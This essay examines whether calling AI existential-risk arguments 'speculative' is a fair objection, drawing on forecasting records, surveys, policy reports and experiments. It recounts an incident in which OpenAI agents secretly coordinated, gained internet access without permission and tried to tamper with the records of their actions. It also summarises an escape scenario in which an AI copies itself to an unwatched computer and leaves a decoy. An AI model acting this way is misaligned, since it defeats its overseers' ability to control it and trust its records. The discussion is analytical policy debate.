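Forecasts of human-level AI have often been far too early. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Good wrote, in the paper that made the intelligence explosion famous, that people would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and that period has not yet ended.

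These failures are a good reason to distrust confident dates, but they don't show that AGI is always decades away. Someone who had said every year since 1965 that AGI was more than twenty years off would have been right for about forty years. If AGI ever arrives, that person will have been wrong for the twenty years before it, with no way to tell from their method that the forecast had become false.

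Recent expert forecasts have tended instead to underestimate progress. The Forecasting Research Institute says that current benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Forecasts for 2025, however, erred in both directions. Respondents to one survey expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, but the best model got 81%, and they underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Predictions on the blog Planned Obsolescence were also too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

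Sceptics rarely give dates, but *My AI Predictions for 2027* does. It predicts that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary will have happened, beyond the hype of 2025, and that AI will still not be meaningfully self-improving. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents already makes the first prediction look doubtful. The second may be hard to score even at the end of 2027, because it depends on what "meaningfully" means.

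## Whether being speculative is an objection

Someone who calls the argument speculative may want other people to disbelieve it, to suspend judgement, or just to spend less time and money on it than on other problems. Each of these responses needs its own justification, and the four complaints people express with the word "speculative" often provide less of it than the critic assumes.

### "It hasn't happened"

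El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, counts "exactly zero instances" of an intelligence explosion in the sixty years since Good's paper, and thinks such a long absence should make people doubt that a catastrophe will happen soon.

The lack of an intelligence explosion so far counts against any claim that one would have happened by now. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and he was wrong. But his mechanism starts only when machines can do the work of AI researchers, and for nearly all of the past sixty years they couldn't. People who accepted this mechanism and people who rejected it would both have expected no explosion before 2025, so its absence gives little reason to prefer either view. Continued absence would be stronger evidence as AI takes over more of the research. If AI did nearly all of it for several years and progress still didn't speed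 up, El Louadi's argument would become strong.

His argument about costs is better because it looks at something the mechanism does predict. If AI were improving itself, each gain should take less effort than the last. He finds instead that annual spending on AI research rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion between 2020 and 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But gains on a test like this have to shrink as scores near 100%, however fast the models are improving.

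### Probabilities nobody can check

If the complaint is that the evidence is indirect, suspending judgement makes more sense than disbelief. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and concluded that nobody can prove or disprove such futures, and that people can only judge their plausibility by examining the assumptions behind them. They found many bold claims with little support. However, their sample left out books, blogs and reports, where the argument's defenders have made many of their most careful arguments.

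In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, because those estimates rest on personal judgement. A probability can also come from past cases or a tested theory. An insurer can count how often similar drivers have crashed, but no past cases are similar enough to humanity's first encounter with superintelligence. An astronomer can use the laws of motion to calculate an asteroid's chance of hitting the Earth, but nobody has a tested model of how AI would cause extinction.

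Asking people with good forecasting records doesn't solve the problem, because ordinary questions barely test anyone's skill with rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance and another gives each 0.1%. The first forecaster's estimates imply a 37% chance that none of them happens, and the second's imply a 90% chance. If none happens, the evidence from all 100 questions favours the second forecaster by only about 2.5 to 1, although their estimates differ tenfold. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median expert put it at 3%. Neither group has a record of predicting extinctions that could show whose estimate is more reliable.

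A government that declines to estimate the risk still has to decide what to do. Suppose a safety rule would cost $1 billion, and officials count the catastrophe as a loss of $100 trillion, roughly one year of the world's output and surely too little for human extinction. The rule then pays for itself if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in 100,000. Officials who reject it as too expensive are in effect assuming that it would lower the probability by less than that, even if they never make an estimate.

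This reply works against anyone who thinks that having no estimate means doing nothing, but it works less well against Narayanan and Kapoor, because nobody can reliably estimate how much the rule would lower the risk either, and a bad rule might raise it. They also argue that a democratic state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. *AI as Normal Technology* recommends measures that make society more resilient and reduce uncertainty, which would help across a wide range of risk estimates. That is a defensible way to decide without a probability. But someone still has to choose how much to spend on resilience, and a person who thinks the risk is 10% will want to spend more than one who thinks it is 0.01%.

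Unreliable estimates are a good reason not to let a policy depend on whether the risk is 3% or 0.38%, but they are not a reason to treat the risk as zero.

### The charge that nobody could refute it

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wants outright disbelief, and he gets there through the complaint that nobody can test the argument. Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI into separate premises. Their reconstruction of Andreessen's case runs roughly as follows:

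1. Arguments for existential risk from AI offer no testable hypothesis and no predictive model.
2. A claim without these is religious speculation and not science.
3. Extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof, and the destruction of humanity by AI is an extraordinary claim.
4. The arguments also contradict themselves, because they imagine an AI that is able to destroy the world yet so limited that a bug or a blindly followed rule could derail it.
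5. They are therefore unfounded speculation.

Some of these premises are ones that the models supplied to connect the things he said, so he might not accept every line.

Truong and colleagues compared this with an argument Yudkowsky made on the same podcast. He describes an AI with internet access that finds security holes, copies itself to a less closely watched computer, improves itself there and leaves a decoy behind. They trace the disagreement to whether arguments of this kind have any testable content and whether the escape story is coherent.

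Andreessen's premise is too sweeping. Parts of the escape story are testable, and something like them has since happened. Chan and colleagues report that before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 agents to work in isolation from one another. The agents instead coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. They didn't then improve themselves in secret, so the incident supports only the early part of the story. A successful prediction is also stronger evidence when failure would have counted against it, so a defender who cites Hugging Face should be able to say which observations would have made them less worried.

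The charge of contradiction is even weaker. A system can be excellent at finding ways to reach a goal that its developers specified badly, as in the earlier examples of goals nobody intended.

Andreessen has a point about predictions without dates. No amount of waiting can refute the claim that someone will eventually build superintelligence, since it might always arrive next year. For the same reason, waiting can't confirm the opposite claim, that nobody ever will. It would be odd to reject the first claim as untestable and then accept the second. This supports suspending judgement about both until someone adds a date or a condition.

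Truong and colleagues compared optimists and pessimists about existential risk and found that the two sides mostly agreed on values but disagreed about what causes what and what will happen. For example, they compared arguments from separate interviews with LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safeguards to keep up, and whether well-behaved AI systems could stop rogue ones. Evidence can at least partly narrow these disagreements. The two men also disagree about whether learning from mistakes, which made jet engines safe, can work if there might be no chance to recover from the first one.

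### When each step becomes testable

Yampolskiy's worry about a first mistake applies to some steps of the argument much more than to others.

| Claim | When people can test it | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Present methods lead to AGI | Now | Benchmark scores keep rising, but AI still can't learn on the job or judge open-ended work |
| Automated research makes AI progress accelerate | Partly now, but the acceleration itself only as it happens | AI does nearly all the research and the pace stays the same |
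| Progress continues to superintelligence | As it happens | AI levels off near the best human experts |
| Superintelligence brings power | Partly now, in areas such as persuasion and hacking, and otherwise as it happens | Much more capable AI gains little influence over people or institutions |
| A misaligned superintelligence would disempower humanity | Conclusively only when it is able to | Nothing conclusive beforehand, though reliable ways of detecting hidden goals would make it less likely |

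Testing a claim against events as they happen is useful only if there is time to respond. The European Union's AI Act took about 40 months from its first draft to its entry into force. In the worked example of self-improvement with r at 1.39, AI research became ten times as fast in 17 months. A legislature that waited for a clear acceleration before drafting a law would finish long after research had reached that speed. If progress accelerates slowly or not at all, waiting does much less harm.

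The charge of untestability is fairest for the last row, since nobody can safely run the decisive test. But this doesn't exempt the whole argument from evidence. People can at least partly test most of the claims it needs before then, and failed tests would make the conclusion less likely.

The last complaint is that the sequence is improbable. Unlike the others, it would justify disbelief, but only if there are reasons to think that particular steps fail, such as an estimate that r is below 1. Calling the sequence speculative doesn't supply such a reason.

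### Acting before the evidence arrives

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by a large group of experts and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the problem of timing an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early on weak evidence, their measures may be useless or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, society may be unprepared, or it may be too late to reduce the risk. The report mentions two ways to ease the dilemma: rules that take effect only when certain warning signs appear, and requirements that developers show a model is safe before releasing it.

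Chan, Bengio and colleagues make a similar appeal. They admit they are very uncertain about an intelligence explosion but think the stakes are high enough to warrant urgent attention. Since progress during an explosion would be too fast for ordinary policymaking, they want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. To notice the start of an explosion, governments would need to know how much of the research AI does and how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient. To judge whether people could lose control, they would need to know how companies decide to use new systems internally, who oversees those systems and what has gone wrong. They find that present reporting laws either don't properly cover AI research inside companies or don't specify what to report.

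The worry about any appeal to high stakes is that the same reasoning would justify unacceptable acts. Bareis and colleagues note that people usually measure a risk by multiplying the size of the loss by its probability. If the loss can be as large as anyone cares to imagine, the probability hardly matters. Suppose that extinction would prevent 10^16 future lives. A policy that lowers the probability of extinction by one in a trillion then saves 10,000 lives on average, so this reasoning would support it even if it killed 9,000 people. Someone who imagines a future with a thousand times as many people could justify killing nine million without any new evidence.

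The same reasoning can also support the opposite policy. I. J. Good thought that humanity's survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Anyone who gives his view even a small probability can multiply it by the same enormous loss and conclude that slowing AI down is intolerably dangerous. A government facing large stakes on both sides has to compare the two probabilities, and for that it needs evidence.

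This objection is very strong against arguments that rely on one chance in a trillion. It is much weaker against someone who, like Carlsmith, puts the risk at 5% or more, since people routinely take expensive precautions against much less likely disasters. But nobody can verify the 5%, so a defender shouldn't rely on it too heavily. A reasonable compromise is to demand better evidence for measures that are more costly and harder to undo. Reporting rules are fairly cheap, and a government can repeal them. They also produce some of the missing evidence, so even sceptics who expect reassuring results have a reason to want them. A permanent worldwide ban on AI research would need a far stronger justification than the fact that catastrophe can't be ruled out.

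### Whether it distracts from present harms

Even cheap measures take up officials' time, and many critics think this is their main drawback. El Louadi considers talk of existential risk mainly an ideological distraction from the power of a few technology companies. He divides the risks of AI into observable ones, such as job losses, biased systems and concentrated power, and speculative ones, such as misaligned superintelligence. He argues that confusing the two has three consequences. Money and attention go to governing something that doesn't exist yet, dominant companies escape regulation by presenting themselves as the only credible guardians of safety, and the public accepts present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse.

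The division is not entirely clean. He calls the three consequences observable, but his figure for job losses, more than 300 million jobs "at risk", is a forecast. His evidence for misdirected resources is the rise in spending on AI research, and most of that money pays for building AI rather than protecting people from it.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) restate the distraction argument as premises in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. According to the argument, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. The next step is that if such talk has these effects, it distracts people from the harm AI does today.

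For each effect, critics need to show that it exists, that talk of existential risk caused it, and that it draws effort away from present harms. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that fear of extinction caused the growth. They think it more likely that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear. The extra investment could also fund work on present problems. Executives were prominent among the signatories of a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, but so were academics and others with no company to protect. One of the paper's writers works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI training, so he is not neutral, but readers can check these points themselves.

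The claim about self-regulation also fits poorly with some recent literature. Chan and colleagues include senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, yet they ask governments to consider mandatory reporting and independent evaluation of such companies. El Louadi could answer that large companies can afford rules that would ruin a small competitor. That danger is real, and it depends on how lawmakers write the rules.

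In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich report three preregistered online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that either presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then said how much various risks concerned them. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. Every group worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

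The experiments are good evidence against the idea that fear of extinction crowds out people's other worries. But they don't measure how legislators divide their time or how funders divide their money. A person can worry about two things at once, while time or money spent on one issue is no longer available for another. The experiments also test the effect of reading a few headlines, not of years of news coverage in which editors have chosen one kind of story over another.

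There is much less evidence about legislators. Bareis and colleagues cite SB 1047, a Californian bill that aimed to prevent catastrophes from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". They report critics' complaint that such bills steer debate away from immediate problems. The governor vetoed SB 1047, but his office said he had signed 17 bills on generative AI in the preceding month, including bills on deepfakes and misinformation. So the debate over SB 1047 didn't stop California from passing laws about present harms, though nobody knows whether those laws would have been stronger without that debate.

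Even if talk of existential risk did distract from other problems, that would be a reason to talk about it less and wouldn't show that the risk is small. A critic can argue for different priorities without denying the risk. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) accepts that developers will eventually have to deal with existential risk and that research on misaligned AI should continue. It recommends putting most of the available effort into more urgent problems because superintelligence seems remote.

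Giving a danger low priority because it is distant makes sense only if it really is distant. In July 2025 Brookings wrote that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician, and that there was therefore plenty of time. Fourteen months later, Chan and colleagues reported that the best systems could complete research tasks that take experts hours or days. Anyone who gave the risk low priority in 2025 because they thought AI agents were far from doing such research now needs a different reason.
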